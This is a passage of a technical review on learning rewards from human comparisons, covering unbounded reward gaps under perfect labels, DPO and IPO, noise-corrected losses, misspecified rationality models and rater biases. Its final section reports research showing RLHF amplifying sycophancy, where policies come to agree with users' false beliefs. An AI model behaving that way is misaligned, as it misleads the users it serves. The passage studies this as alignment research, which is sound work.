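Uneven sampling can distort the spacing too. Suppose λ is 0.1 and the rater compares the two lower outcomes 100 times but each of the other pairs only once. The learned gap is then about 5.5 between the lower two outcomes and 1.1 between the upper two, even though the true lower gap is one ninth of the upper one. This matters when a system keeps collecting comparisons of its policy's current behaviour, because some kinds of outcome then come up far more often than others.

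### The cost of equal gaps

A coin flip between the worst and best outcomes has a true expected utility of 5, while the middle outcome has a utility of 1. The learned reward is −a for the worst outcome, 0 for the middle one and a for the best, so the coin flip also averages 0. An agent trained on this reward would be indifferent between the coin flip and the middle outcome, and any small penalty for gambling would make it choose the middle outcome, losing four units of expected utility.

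The agent should gamble whenever the chance of the best outcome is above 10%, but the learned reward favours gambling only above 50%. At 40%, the agent turns down a gamble with an expected value of 4 for an outcome worth 1. Changing λ doesn't help, because a cancels out of the comparison.

The mistake can also go the other way. If the true utilities were 0, 9 and 10, an oracle rater would give the same labels and the fit would give the same rewards. The agent would then choose a 60% chance of the best outcome, which has an expected utility of 6, over a guaranteed 9.

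### Other ways of setting the scale

Many reward models have no explicit penalty on their outputs, but something else always keeps the rewards finite, often just the end of training. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) describes how the fit changes as training continues. Its theorem covers linear models trained by plain gradient descent on data that some choice of weights classifies without error. A linear reward fitted to an oracle's labels meets this description.

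"The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data" proves that after t steps the weights equal ŵ × log t plus a remainder, which stays bounded for almost all data sets. The vector ŵ is the maximum-margin solution, meaning the shortest weight vector that scores the preferred outcome at least 1 higher in every comparison. If each of the three outcomes has its own weight, ŵ is (−1, 0, 1), so training ten times as long adds about 2.3 to the gap between each pair of neighbours. ŵ also spaces any longer list of outcomes evenly, provided that each outcome has its own weight and the data include every pair of neighbours.

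Growth this slow can look like convergence. The loss falls roughly as 1/t, so after a few thousand steps it is close to zero and hardly changes on a plot. But the rewards keep growing by the same amount each time training gets ten times longer.

A common rule is to stop training when the loss on held-out comparisons begins to rise. Suppose that the learned reward ranks 10% of held-out pairs wrongly and that the gap between the two rewards is the same size in every pair. The held-out loss is then lowest at a gap of 2.2, where the Bradley-Terry model predicts 10% errors. Stopping there makes the scale of the reward depend on how often the model fails to generalise, even though the rater made no mistakes.

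Weight decay shrinks a model's parameters slightly at every step, which indirectly limits the rewards. Soudry and colleagues cite a 2004 proof that a linear model's fit approaches the maximum-margin direction as this kind of penalty approaches zero. A penalty of ordinary size generally leads to a different direction, so it can change the relative sizes of the gaps as well as their scale.

Another option is to restrict the reward network's output to a fixed range, such as −1 to 1. The best fit for the three outcomes is then −1, 0 and 1, which implies that the rater gets neighbouring outcomes wrong 27% of the time. The restriction is much looser when the rater compares segments, because the system adds up the rewards of all the steps in each segment. The totals of two 25-step segments can differ by as much as 50, where the predicted error rate is practically zero.

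Label smoothing replaces each certain label with a probability, for example 95% for the chosen item and 5% for the other. The best reward gap for a single pair is then log(0.95/0.05), or 2.94. The three outcomes can't all be 2.94 apart, so the best fit gives them rewards of −2.31, 0 and 2.31. On average, this has the same effect as flipping 5% of the labels at random. The 10% allowance for random answers in the 2017 experiments limits how much any single label can add to the loss, but a wider gap still reduces the loss, so there is no finite best fit with oracle labels.

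### When outcomes share features

The results so far assume that each outcome has a separate reward. When outcomes share features, the relative sizes of the gaps between rewards can be meaningful, even though the overall scale still grows without limit.

The earlier rater pays £3 but not £5 to save ten minutes, so a pound is worth between 2 and 3.3 minutes to them. The maximum-margin solution gives a minute a weight of 0.4 and a pound a weight of 1, which makes a pound worth 2.5 minutes. As training continues, both weights grow in proportion to log t, but their ratio settles at 2.5. If further choices narrowed the range, the fitted ratio would have to fall within the narrower range.

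The ratio takes much longer to settle than the ranking. Soudry and colleagues show that the distance between the fitted direction and its limit usually shrinks only as 1/log t. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes late training as lengthening the weight vector while slowly rotating it towards the maximum-margin direction. An experimenter interested in trade-offs therefore has a reason to keep training long after the model predicts every label correctly, although this also inflates the scale.

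The theorem applies to plain gradient descent. Soudry and colleagues note that adaptive methods such as Adam, a standard choice for neural networks, lead to different solutions. Fitting the same perfect labels with different optimisers may therefore produce different trade-offs when more than one is consistent with the labels.

Kaufmann and colleagues accept that one-sided labels could push the reward gaps towards infinity, but argue that a neural network's smoothness regularises the fit and produces finite, meaningful differences. For example, if the network has learned that A is better than B, and C closely resembles B, it will tend to place A above C by a similar amount.

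Smoothness is a good reason to expect the learned rewards to contain some information about relative gaps. It doesn't explain why their scale should be finite, because a linear model is as smooth as a model can be and its weights still diverge when fitted to perfect labels. In a network, the limit on the scale more plausibly comes from weight decay and the finite number of training steps.

As evidence, Kaufmann and colleagues report that a standard Bradley-Terry fit scored clearly above zero on their Pearson distance correlation in all their synthetic data sets, including one with error-free labels. But this is weak evidence, because a reward that captures only the order of the outcomes can also score above zero. Evenly spaced rewards for the outcomes worth 0, 1 and 10 have a correlation of 0.59 with the true gaps over the three pairs, since the best and worst outcomes are always furthest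 apart. A stricter test would compare the learned reward with an evenly spaced ranking of the same items.

Features also can't make two groups of items comparable if the data never connect them. Kaufmann and colleagues give the example of a data set that compares poems with poems and code with code, but never a poem with code. The learned reward will still score every poem and every program, but the labels provide no basis for comparing a poem's score with a program's.

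### Unbounded growth with human labels

This problem can also arise with human raters. In many human data sets, each pair enters training with a single label, so no pair has conflicting labels. If a large model can fit nearly all of those labels, the result is much the same as with an oracle, even though some of the labels are mistakes.

In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied labels that also grade the strength of a preference, on a seven-point scale from "significantly worse" to "significantly better". Their method learns a set of thresholds along with the reward function. The grade of a comparison depends on which two thresholds the reward gap falls between.

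Grades don't stop the gaps from growing, because the thresholds can move too. If the thresholds were fixed, a gap that grew too wide would count as a stronger preference than the rater stated. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if the model places every training example between the right thresholds, multiplying all the rewards and thresholds by any number above one reduces the loss. Grades therefore constrain the relative sizes of the gaps, which ordinary labels from an oracle don't, but they don't limit the overall scale.

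The same thing happened when they trained an eight-billion-parameter language model on a data set of graded human comparisons. Without a penalty, the thresholds grew throughout training, and the rewards for preferred and rejected responses kept moving apart on both the training and evaluation data. Penalising the squared thresholds with a weight of 0.1 or 1 stopped this. On the evaluation data, preferred responses then settled at rewards of about 0 to 2 and rejected ones at about −1 to −2. The penalty applied only to the thresholds, but it also affected the rewards because the loss links the two.

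Afsharrad and colleagues also tried weight decay on the model's parameters and found no improvement. They selected each final model by its accuracy on held-out pairs, which doesn't depend on the scale of the rewards, because multiplying every reward by a positive constant leaves the rankings unchanged.

One of their headline comparisons depends on the scale of the rewards. On a standard test of reward models, their graded model ranked 282 pairs wrongly, a clear improvement on the 433 that an ordinary Bradley-Terry model got wrong. They also report that the average reward gap on wrongly ranked pairs fell from 3.83 to 0.50, a reduction of 87%, and describe the graded model as better calibrated. But dividing all of the ordinary model's rewards by eight would have reduced its average gap by about as much without correcting any errors. The raw gaps therefore can't show how much of the reduction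 came from more accurate ranking and how much from the penalty.

An older approach, which Afsharrad and colleagues criticise as arbitrary, turns each grade of preference into a smoothed label. One version assigns probabilities of 95%, 85%, 75% and 65% to four grades, from strongest to weakest. Under the Bradley-Terry model, these correspond to utility gaps of 2.94, 1.73, 1.10 and 0.62. The gaps are finite and widen as preferences get stronger, but whoever chooses the probabilities also chooses the utility scale.

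### Direct preference optimisation

The scale of a learned reward matters most when a policy trains on it, because the scale determines how strongly the KL penalty holds the policy back. Let τ be the weight of that penalty and π_ref the reference policy, the one from which training starts. For a reward r, the best policy gives each response y a probability proportional to

π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/τ).

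Suppose the reference policy gives the best and middle outcomes equal probability and τ is 1. If a penalty of λ = 0.1 on the reward model produces a reward gap of 1.76 between these outcomes, the trained policy favours the best over the middle by about 6 to 1. With λ = 0.01, the ratio is about 30 to 1. The labels and the KL penalty are the same in both cases.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues in 2023, trains the policy without a separate reward model. It rearranges the formula to express the reward in terms of the policy, as τ × log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) up to a constant. DPO then puts this implied reward into the Bradley-Terry loss and adjusts the policy to fit the labels.

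Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) showed in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that if the rater always prefers one response to another, the implied reward gap that best fits the labels is infinite. The policy can reach that gap only by reducing the probability of the losing response to zero. This is true for every finite τ, because an infinite gap divided by τ is still infinite, so the pull towards the reference policy disappears.

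Azar and colleagues also prove that DPO and the two-stage method lead to the same best policy whenever finite rewards minimise the Bradley-Terry loss. Oracle labels violate that condition. In practice the two-stage method may work better, because a real reward model underfits the labels and its reward gaps stay well short of infinite. Azar and colleagues consider this underfitting crucial for keeping the final policy close to the reference. Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, likewise describe the learned reward as an important source of regularisation that DPO removes.

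This can happen even when raters are imperfect. If people prefer one response 80% of the time, there is a 51% chance that three independent labels will all favour it. With one label per pair, every pair is one-sided.

Azar and colleagues demonstrated the effect with three possible responses and no prompts. They trained DPO for 18,000 steps on one label for each pair, all consistent with a single ranking. At every value of τ they tried, DPO moved nearly all the probability to the top response. They also warn that if a response never wins a comparison, DPO pushes its probability to zero. They expect such responses to be much more common in real data, because a small data set can include most responses only once or twice.

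A language model uses the same parameters for many responses, so conflicting labels on similar responses may keep some of the gaps finite. The three-response experiment can't show how often that happens.

### Identity preference optimisation

Azar and colleagues propose identity preference optimisation (IPO) as a remedy. They show that, when the Bradley-Terry model holds, DPO in effect maximises the logarithm of the odds that a response wins, which has no upper limit. IPO instead maximises the probability of winning, which can't exceed one. Under IPO, a response's implied reward is its average win rate against responses from the policy that produced the data. Because this reward is bounded, the KL penalty continues to constrain the policy. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) also attributes DPO's overoptimisation to an unbounded implied reward outweighing the KL term.

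For two responses that start out equally likely, the best policies give the preferred response these probabilities:

| Method and labels | τ = 0.1 | τ = 1 | τ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, preferred 80% of the time | over 99.9% | 80% | 53% |
| DPO, always preferred | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| IPO, preferred 80% of the time | 95% | 57% | 51% |
| IPO, always preferred | 99.3% | 62% | 51% |

IPO trains the policy to shift the log-odds of the preferred response over the other by a fixed target of 1/(2τ), relative to the reference policy. Its loss is the squared difference between the actual shift and this target, so shifting further past the target increases the loss, whereas under DPO the loss would keep falling.

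The fixed target can also be too small. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that IPO can fit a label perfectly and still leave the pair in the wrong order. Suppose the reference policy is 100 times more likely to produce the worse response, and τ is 0.5. The target shift is then 1, and a policy that reaches it exactly is still 37 times more likely to produce the worse response. With τ = 0.1 the target is 5, just enough to reverse the order.

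IPO also constrains only the ratio between the probabilities of two responses. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that each response's own probability can still move far from the reference. Suppose three responses start out equally likely, the data compare only two of them, and τ is 0.5. A policy that gives the preferred response 49%, the rejected one 18% and the third 33% fits the label exactly. So does a policy that gives them 7.3%, 2.7% and 90%, which puts most of its probability on the response that nobody judged.

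IPO does not recover the missing gaps either. Suppose an oracle rater compares the outcomes worth 0, 1 and 10, and the data come from a policy that produces them equally often. If an outcome counts as winning half the time against itself, the win rates are 1/6, 1/2 and 5/6. The implied rewards are finite but evenly spaced, just as they were with a penalty on the rewards.

Boltzmann-noisy labels with β = 1 would help only partly. The win rates become 0.26, 0.41 and 0.83, so the upper gap is 2.7 times the lower one, when it should be nine times. Win rates compress large gaps because a response that already wins nearly every comparison can't win many more. Azar and colleagues regard this as an advantage, since an improvement from 99% to 99.9% raises the log-odds as much as one from 50% to 91%. But if the rater's errors really follow the Bradley-Terry formula, those two improvements are equal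 gains in utility, and IPO discards part of the cardinal information that the errors provide.

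## Random errors and the error rate the model assumes

Unlike Boltzmann noise, flip noise reveals only the order of the outcomes. With enough labels, every outcome loses some comparisons, so the fit has a finite solution, but the sizes of the learned reward gaps do not depend on the sizes of the true ones.

Suppose an oracle rater compares the outcomes worth 0, 1 and 10, and a fault in the recording software then reverses each label with probability e. With many labels for each pair, the better outcome wins a share 1 − e of them. The problem is symmetric, as it was with perfect labels, so the learned rewards are −a, 0 and a. At the best fit, the wins that the model predicts for the top outcome equal the wins it actually has, which gives

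logistic(a) + logistic(2a) = 2(1 − e).

| Flip rate e | Learned rewards | Predicted error rate, neighbouring outcomes | Predicted error rate, best against worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −3.91, 0, 3.91 | 2% | 0.04% |
| 10% | −1.63, 0, 1.63 | 16% | 4% |
| 25% | −0.76, 0, 0.76 | 32% | 18% |
| 40% | −0.27, 0, 0.27 | 43% | 37% |

The equation doesn't contain the true utilities, so outcomes worth 0, 9 and 10 would get the same learned rewards. As the last two columns show, the real error rate is the same for all three pairs, but the Bradley-Terry model can't reproduce that, so it predicts too many errors between neighbours and too few between the extremes. If a rater gets easy comparisons wrong more often than the fitted model predicts, flips are a likely cause.

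A more realistic rater is inconsistent on close calls and also makes occasional random errors. With β = 1 and 5% flips, the rater picks the better of the two lower outcomes 71% of the time and gets each of the other pairs right 95% of the time. Fitting the plain Bradley-Terry model to unlimited labels from this rater gives gaps of 0.80 and 2.61, so the upper gap is 3.3 times the lower one instead of nine times. Flips distort large gaps most because a 5% flip rate limits the odds of picking the better outcome to 19 to 1.

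### Including the flips in the model

A label can favour A for two reasons. Either the rater chose A and the label survived, or the rater chose B and a flip reversed it. If d is the learned reward of A minus that of B, the corrected model is

P(label favours A) = (1 − e) × logistic(d) + e × logistic(−d).

The fit then minimises the negative logarithm of this probability. Christiano and colleagues used the same form in 2017 to allow for random answers, with e = 0.05.

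The correction works for the hesitant and careless rater. The win rate between the two lower outcomes is 0.708, and (0.708 − 0.05)/0.9 is 0.731, which corresponds to a gap of exactly 1. With unlimited labels and the right e, the correction gives an upper gap of 9.

The correction works only if the rater also makes Boltzmann errors. If an oracle rater's labels are wrong only because of random flips, the corrected model accounts for every error as a flip, and the best-fitting reward gaps are infinite again. Without the correction, the gaps had to stay finite to fit those errors.

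It also takes far more data. Measuring the gap of 1 to a standard error of 0.23 takes 130 comparisons instead of 100, but measuring the gap of 9 that precisely by comparing its two outcomes directly takes 76 million instead of 160,000. Flips now far outnumber the rater's informative errors on that pair, which occur about once in 8,100 answers. The result is very sensitive to e. If the program assumes 4.9% flips when the true rate is 5%, the estimated gap from that pair alone is 6.7 instead of 9. If it assumes 5.02%, the estimate is infinite. Intermediate outcomes are therefore even more useful than they were without flips.

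### A corrected loss for language models

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, derive a loss for training reward models on flipped labels:

loss = −log((exp(d) + k) / (exp(d) + 1)), where k = e/(1 − e)

and d is the reward of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. Multiplying the fraction by 1 − e turns it into the corrected probability above, so the two losses differ only by a constant and have the same best fit. A second version of the loss applies the same correction to DPO.

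The correction changes which labels influence training most. Suppose the model scores the rejected response 5 points above the preferred one. Under the ordinary loss, the gradient with respect to the score gap has magnitude 0.99, close to the maximum of 1. Under the corrected loss with e = 0.2, it is about 0.02, because a label that contradicts the model so strongly is probably flipped. The corrected gradient is largest, at one third, for pairs the model scores similarly. However, a correct label also has this little influence when the model is confidently wrong.

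Nobody knows the flip rate in a real data set, so Wang and colleagues treat the assumed rate, k, as a setting to tune. They prove that minimizing the loss still gives the right solution if k is too high, as long as it is below one half. But they assume that the underlying rater is an oracle, whose preferences are always certain. The right solution is then an infinite gap, and overestimating the flip rate doesn't change that.

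Overestimating the rate of random errors distorts the rewards learned from a Boltzmann-noisy rater. Suppose β is 1 and no labels are flipped, but the model assumes that 20% are. It then learns a reward gap of 2.0 for a pair whose true gap is 1, and an infinite gap for any pair whose true gap is above 1.4. Each pair stays in the right order, but the relative sizes of the gaps are wrong.

The experiments test the order. Wang and colleagues trained reward models on human comparisons, some of which they deliberately flipped, and used each one to pick the best of 20 responses. GPT-5 then judged the chosen response against the default response of the model that had generated them. These are the win rates for a three-billion-parameter model on a summarisation data set:

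| Labels flipped on purpose | Ordinary loss | Corrected loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.4% | 82.8% |
| 20% | 76.4% | 83.2% |
| 40% | 69.1% | 77.5% |

On a dialogue data set with 40% of labels flipped, a smaller model's win rate was 43.9% with the ordinary loss and 58.2% with the corrected one. The correction therefore seems well worth using for choosing among responses. But best-of-20 depends only on how a reward model ranks the responses, so these results don't show whether the differences between the corrected rewards are the right size.

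### Assuming the wrong β

A Boltzmann model of a rater also assumes an error rate, set through β. Most research on wrong values of β comes from inverse reinforcement learning, where a program infers the reward by watching someone perform a task. In the Boltzmann version, the person chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(β × Q), where Q is the total reward expected after that action. A comparison is a simpler case, with two options and no later steps.

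Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, studied both kinds of data, along with e-stops, in which a person chooses when to halt a robot. Simulated people gave five pieces of feedback about a small grid world where rewards depended on the colours of the squares. The program used Bayes' rule to update the probabilities of 1,000 candidate reward functions. One version always used β = 1, one was given the true β, and one estimated β beforehand from feedback about four known reward functions.

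When the simulated people were much noisier than β = 1 implies, the version that assumed β = 1 learned clearly worse rewards. The version with an estimated β did about as well as the version given the true β. Setting β too low did much less harm than setting it too high.

Their Proposition 3 explains the harm. If a person chooses an option whose true reward is Δ below the best available, the model gives that choice a probability of at most exp(−βΔ) under the true reward function, where β is the value the model assumes. Each such mistake therefore lowers the likelihood of the true reward function by a factor that grows exponentially with β.

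A small example shows the asymmetry. Suppose a rater compares ten pairs, each with a true reward gap of 1, and gets three wrong. The program must choose between the true reward function and one that gives both options in every pair the same reward.

| Assumed β | Chance of a right answer under the true reward | Chance of a wrong answer | Support for the true reward over "no difference" |
|---|---|---|---|
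| 0.2 | 55% | 45% | 1.4 to 1 |
| 1 | 73% | 27% | 2.2 to 1 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.7% | 1 to 3,400 |

A right answer can at most double the support for the true reward, since its probability can rise only from one half to one, but a wrong answer can reduce that support without limit. If β is too high, three mistakes therefore outweigh seven right answers, whereas if β is too low, the program learns slowly but still favors the true reward.

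Ghosal and colleagues also argue that a low β is safe when the person makes no mistakes. Their Proposition 1 states that the true reward function is then a maximum-likelihood estimate for any finite β. This can't be true in general, because doubling every reward makes perfect answers more likely, as with the oracle labels earlier. Their experiments and the asymmetry above are better reasons to err on the low side.

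That advice also has an exception when the program chooses its own questions, because β then affects which questions look useful. In one test, the simulated people were very accurate on comparisons (β = 10) and very poor at demonstrations (β = 0.1). A program that assumed β = 1 for everything underrated the comparisons, and using the correct values to choose questions made a large difference. Even when β was the same for every kind of feedback, comparisons were more informative than demonstrations at low β and less informative at high β.

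Ghosal and colleagues then tested seven people, who each gave five comparisons and five demonstrations for each of five reward functions. Slippery controls made the demonstrations difficult. Estimating β improved what the program learned from demonstrations, but not from comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. This is only a small check, but it agrees with the simulations.

### Why a wrong β can also be harmless

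In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) consider a program that learns from a Boltzmann-noisy demonstrator but assumes the wrong β, which they call the temperature. They prove that the learned reward still ranks all policies in the correct order, however wrong the β is (Theorem 3.2).

The scale of the reward can compensate for a wrong β, as it can in the Bradley-Terry model. If the demonstrator's β is 0.5 and the program assumes 1, the program learns every reward at half its true size and predicts the same behaviour as it would with the correct β. Similarly, a rater with β = 0.5 comparing the outcomes worth 0, 1 and 10 would produce learned rewards of 0, 0.5 and 5, which lead to the same choices between gambles as the true values.

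This is compatible with the results of Ghosal and colleagues because the set-ups differ in two ways. In the theorem, the program has unlimited data, so it knows exactly how often the demonstrator takes each action. It can also choose any reward function, including a rescaled copy of the true one.

In the ten-comparison example, the program could not rescale the rewards, because it assumed β = 5 and could choose only between gaps of 1 and 0. If it could have chosen any gap, it would have chosen 0.17, which predicts the observed 70% of right answers. Without that freedom, more data would not have helped. A rater with β = 1 is right 73% of the time, and if the program assumes β = 5, more answers make a gap of 0 look more likely. A prior that favours rewards of a certain size has a similar effect when data are scarce, but enough data can overcome it if the prior doesn't rule out the right size.

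Feedback with mixed error rates distorts the learned reward even with unlimited data and no restriction on size. Suppose a rater judges essays when fresh, with β = 2, and computer code when tired, with β = 0.5. A reward model that assumes β = 1 for both will double the gaps between essays and halve those between pieces of code. Rescaling the whole reward can't correct both errors, so the reward will weight differences between essays four times too heavily relative to differences between pieces of code.

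A wrong reward scale also changes how strongly a KL penalty constrains the policy. Under the theorem, the learned reward ranks policies correctly by expected reward, but a policy trained with the penalty maximises expected reward minus the penalty.

For demonstrations, the guarantee doesn't extend to the model's other parameters. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that they rank all policies identically. If the assumed discount factor or the assumed model of how actions change the environment is even slightly wrong, no distance below 0.5 can be guaranteed in any environment where actions affect what happens next. A rater who compares finished segments by their undiscounted total reward avoids both problems, because the comparison uses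 neither a discount factor nor a forecast.

The exemption for β probably applies to many models besides the Boltzmann model. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the same two researchers show that if behaviour changes continuously with the reward and never depends on its scale, it can't depend on the reward at all. Shrinking any reward towards zero would leave the behaviour unchanged, so by continuity every reward would produce the same behaviour as a reward of zero. A useful continuous model must therefore respond to scale for at least some rewards, and a parameter such as β can offset a change in scale.

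### When a small modelling error stays small

When only β is wrong, the model still has the right form. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied what happens when the form is slightly wrong too. They considered only demonstrations, and measured the modelling error by the KL divergence between the demonstrator's real and assumed behaviour.

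Hong and colleagues first show that for any set of demonstrations with continuous actions, such as how hard to turn a wheel, they can construct a demonstrator whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model but whose true reward is far from the learned one. They make the demonstrator vastly more likely to take exactly the actions in the data under one particular reward. Each increase in probability covers such a narrow range of actions that the overall divergence from the model stays tiny. They consider such a demonstrator unlikely in practice, which seems fair, since its peculiarities have to match the data set.

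Their second result gives a bound under an assumption called strong log-concavity. The log-probability of each choice, as a function of the reward parameters, must curve downwards everywhere by at least some amount c. In that case

expected squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence,

so improving the model of the demonstrator steadily tightens the limit on the error.

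The bound's usefulness depends on c. For a Bradley-Terry comparison with β = 1, the curvature at a gap of d is logistic(d) × logistic(−d). If gaps are at most 1, the factor 2/c is about 10. If they can be as large as 9, it is about 16,000, and the bound is nearly useless. Flip noise breaks the assumption behind the bound. The log-probability of a label that contradicts the reward levels off near log e instead of falling ever more steeply, so it curves upwards there. The bound therefore doesn't cover a rater who sometimes picks the wrong option by accident, even though such a rater seems ordinary.

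In experiments by Hong and colleagues, small errors in the model of the demonstrator led to small errors in the learned reward. They simulated demonstrators in grid worlds and a spacecraft-landing game who were short-sighted or misjudged the effects of their actions. They also trained a policy to imitate ten human players of the game, then moved the assumed model gradually from near-perfect play towards that policy. The learned reward improved as the model became more accurate. Each task had only one unknown number to learn, such as the position of the landing pad, so the reward could go wrong in few ways.

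Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues measure error by the distance between reward parameters. Multiplying a reward by 1,000 changes its parameters greatly without changing how it ranks policies, while a tiny reward and its negative have nearly the same parameters but rank policies in opposite orders. A Boltzmann-noisy demonstrator behaves almost randomly under either of these tiny rewards, so a very small modelling error can be enough to mistake one for the other. Hong and colleagues' bound is therefore most informative when the true rewards are large compared with the error it allows.

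### Assuming perfection, or assuming noise

An experimenter unsure whether a person makes mistakes can compare the cost of each wrong guess. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, did so with demonstrations in random grid worlds containing seven rewarded or penalised squares. They trained a neural network to imitate either a perfect planner or a Boltzmann-noisy one, then used it to work out the reward behind 8,000 demonstrations. A perfect planner finally acted on the learned reward, earning these shares of the highest possible true reward:

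| Actual demonstrator | Assumed perfect | Assumed Boltzmann-noisy |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 87.3% | 73.9% |
| Boltzmann-noisy | 8.5% | 90.7% |

Wrongly assuming a perfect demonstrator lowers the result by 82 percentage points, compared with 13 for wrongly assuming a noisy one. Assuming perfection amounts to assuming an infinite β, so this is an extreme form of the asymmetry that Ghosal and colleagues found. Replacing the neural network with an exact planning algorithm raised the result for the perfect demonstrator to 98.1%, but the result for the noisy one was still only 8.7%. This fits Skalse and Abate's proof that the assumption of optimal behaviour tolerates no misspecification.

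Assuming perfection did not always reduce the reward so much. When a noisy demonstrator also overestimated the risk of a move going wrong, the program that assumed perfection still earned 86.7%. Instead of assuming how the demonstrator plans, a third approach learned this from 7,000 tasks with known rewards. It earned 86.9% with the perfect demonstrator and 91.4% with the noisy one, close to what the better assumption earned in each case.

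### Irrational behaviour can be more informative

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that an irrational demonstrator can reveal more about the reward than one the program knows to be perfect, though the first row of that table might suggest otherwise. They also studied demonstrations, using simulated people with eight kinds of irrationality, including Boltzmann noise, short-sightedness, optimism and loss aversion. In small random environments, the program knew exactly how each person made decisions and had to identify the reward among 64 candidates. With 30 observed actions, every kind except the one based on loss aversion had some setting that revealed more about the reward than perfect rationality did.

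For Boltzmann noise, as with comparisons, the reason is that error rates show how much better one action is than another. Chan and colleagues prove that when the same action is best under every candidate reward, the noisy agent's action probabilities can identify the reward completely, while the perfect agent's behaviour carries no information about it. The proof assumes the program knows those probabilities exactly, so it also concerns unlimited data.

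Other irrationalities help by making behaviour vary more with the reward. In a driving simulation, a car that planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all four possible rewards, so its behaviour gave almost no information about which one it had. A car that planned only three steps ahead sometimes left the road to overtake if it valued speed enough, and watching it removed about half of the program's uncertainty about the reward.

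All of this depends on having the right model. When Chan and colleagues had the program treat every irrational person as Boltzmann-noisy with β = 10, it often did worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its initial beliefs. It often did much better when it was given the right kind of irrationality, even without the exact strength.

These results don't show how much of the damage came from the wrong kind of model and how much from the high β. A β of 10 treats people as highly reliable, and overestimating reliability is more dangerous than underestimating it. Ghosal and colleagues estimated β for demonstrators with similar biases. This improved the learned reward when the demonstrators were short-sighted, but made almost no difference when they were optimistic about their chances. For the most optimistic demonstrators, no value of β came close to describing their behavior.

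## Errors that depend on what is being compared

Under Boltzmann noise, and under flip noise below 50%, the better of two outcomes still wins most comparisons between them, so with many labels the learned reward usually ranks them correctly. But an error tied to some quality of the outcomes can make the worse one win most of the time, and the learned reward then ranks it higher.

### A rater who misses most of the correctness

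Suppose the true utility of a chatbot's response is its correctness plus its fluency, but the rater registers only a quarter of the correctness, perhaps because checking facts takes time. Response A has correctness 2 and fluency 0. Response B has correctness 0 and fluency 1. The true utilities are 2 and 1, so a Boltzmann-noisy rater with β = 1 who registered correctness fully would pick A about 73% of the time. This rater perceives utilities of 0.5 and 1, and so picks A only about 38% of the time.

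Collecting more labels makes the wrong answer, B, look more certain. A single label favours B with probability 62%, the majority of 11 labels with probability 80%, and the majority of 101 labels with probability 99%.

A reward model with one weight for each quality would learn a weight of 0.25 for correctness and 1 for fluency, when both true weights are 1. A policy trained on this reward would give up three points of correctness to gain one point of fluency, losing two units of true utility each time. Rescaling the reward could correct a wrong β, but not this error, because the ratio of the weights is wrong.

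No one could detect this problem from the labels alone, because the two learned weights reproduce all of this rater's choice probabilities exactly. The reward model would therefore predict new comparisons from the same rater as well as any model could. With human labels, someone would have to check the facts independently to find the problem.

The bias is also easy to miss when the two qualities don't conflict. If two responses are equally fluent and differ by 2 in correctness, this rater picks the more correct one 62% of the time instead of 88%. On a test made up of such pairs, the rater would look inattentive but not biased.

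*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects evidence that human raters favour longer responses and responses that match the user's beliefs. Correcting for such a preference can introduce other errors. Two methods that weakened the link between reward and length also lowered overall accuracy, and they more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where raters wanted a longer answer. Length is sometimes a sign of quality, and a correction that treats it only as a bias discards that information.

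A bias can be too small to notice in the labels and still change the policy. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) discusses biases caused by raters' state when they judge, which raters working under the same conditions may share. In one of its illustrations, a choice probability shifts from 50% to 53%. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that adds 0.12 to the reward gap. If the two responses are equally good and equally likely at the start, a policy trained with a KL penalty of weight 0.1 would come to favour the one with the higher reward by 3.3 to 1.

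### Agreeing with a mistaken user

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show how one such bias passes from the labels to the policy. They compare responses that agree with a false belief in the user's prompt with responses that correct it. For each pair, they take the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing response, then average over all pairs. They prove that, if the Bradley-Terry model can reproduce the raters' choice probabilities and data are unlimited, the learned reward favours agreement on average exactly when the mean log-odds are positive. When it does, a small amount of optimisation makes the policy agree with false beliefs more often.

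The average log-odds that raters prefer agreement can be negative even if they usually prefer it. Suppose an agreeing response beats nine of ten corrections 60% of the time, but loses to the tenth, an excellent one, 99% of the time. The log-odds are 0.41 in each of the first nine pairs and −4.6 in the last, so the average is about −0.1 and the learned reward slightly favours correcting the user. Counting how often raters prefer agreement is therefore not enough to predict the effect on the learned reward.

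Shapira and colleagues also tested publicly available reward models. For each prompt they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses, and on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts the agreeing ones scored higher on average. Best-of-n sampling then made agreement more common on those prompts as n grew, and less common on the others. This confirms that a reward model's preference for agreement carries over into behaviour. It doesn't show that raters caused the preference, because the experiment measured reward models and not the people whose labels trained them. A reward model might also favour agreement because it can't distinguish true responses from false ones.

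They suggest that the bias will be strongest when the same person writes a prompt and labels the responses, because the labeler then shares the false belief behind the prompt. They have not tested this, but testing it with human raters would be cheap. A simulation could include the effect by giving the simulated rater the same false belief.

### Hard because close, or hard because hidden

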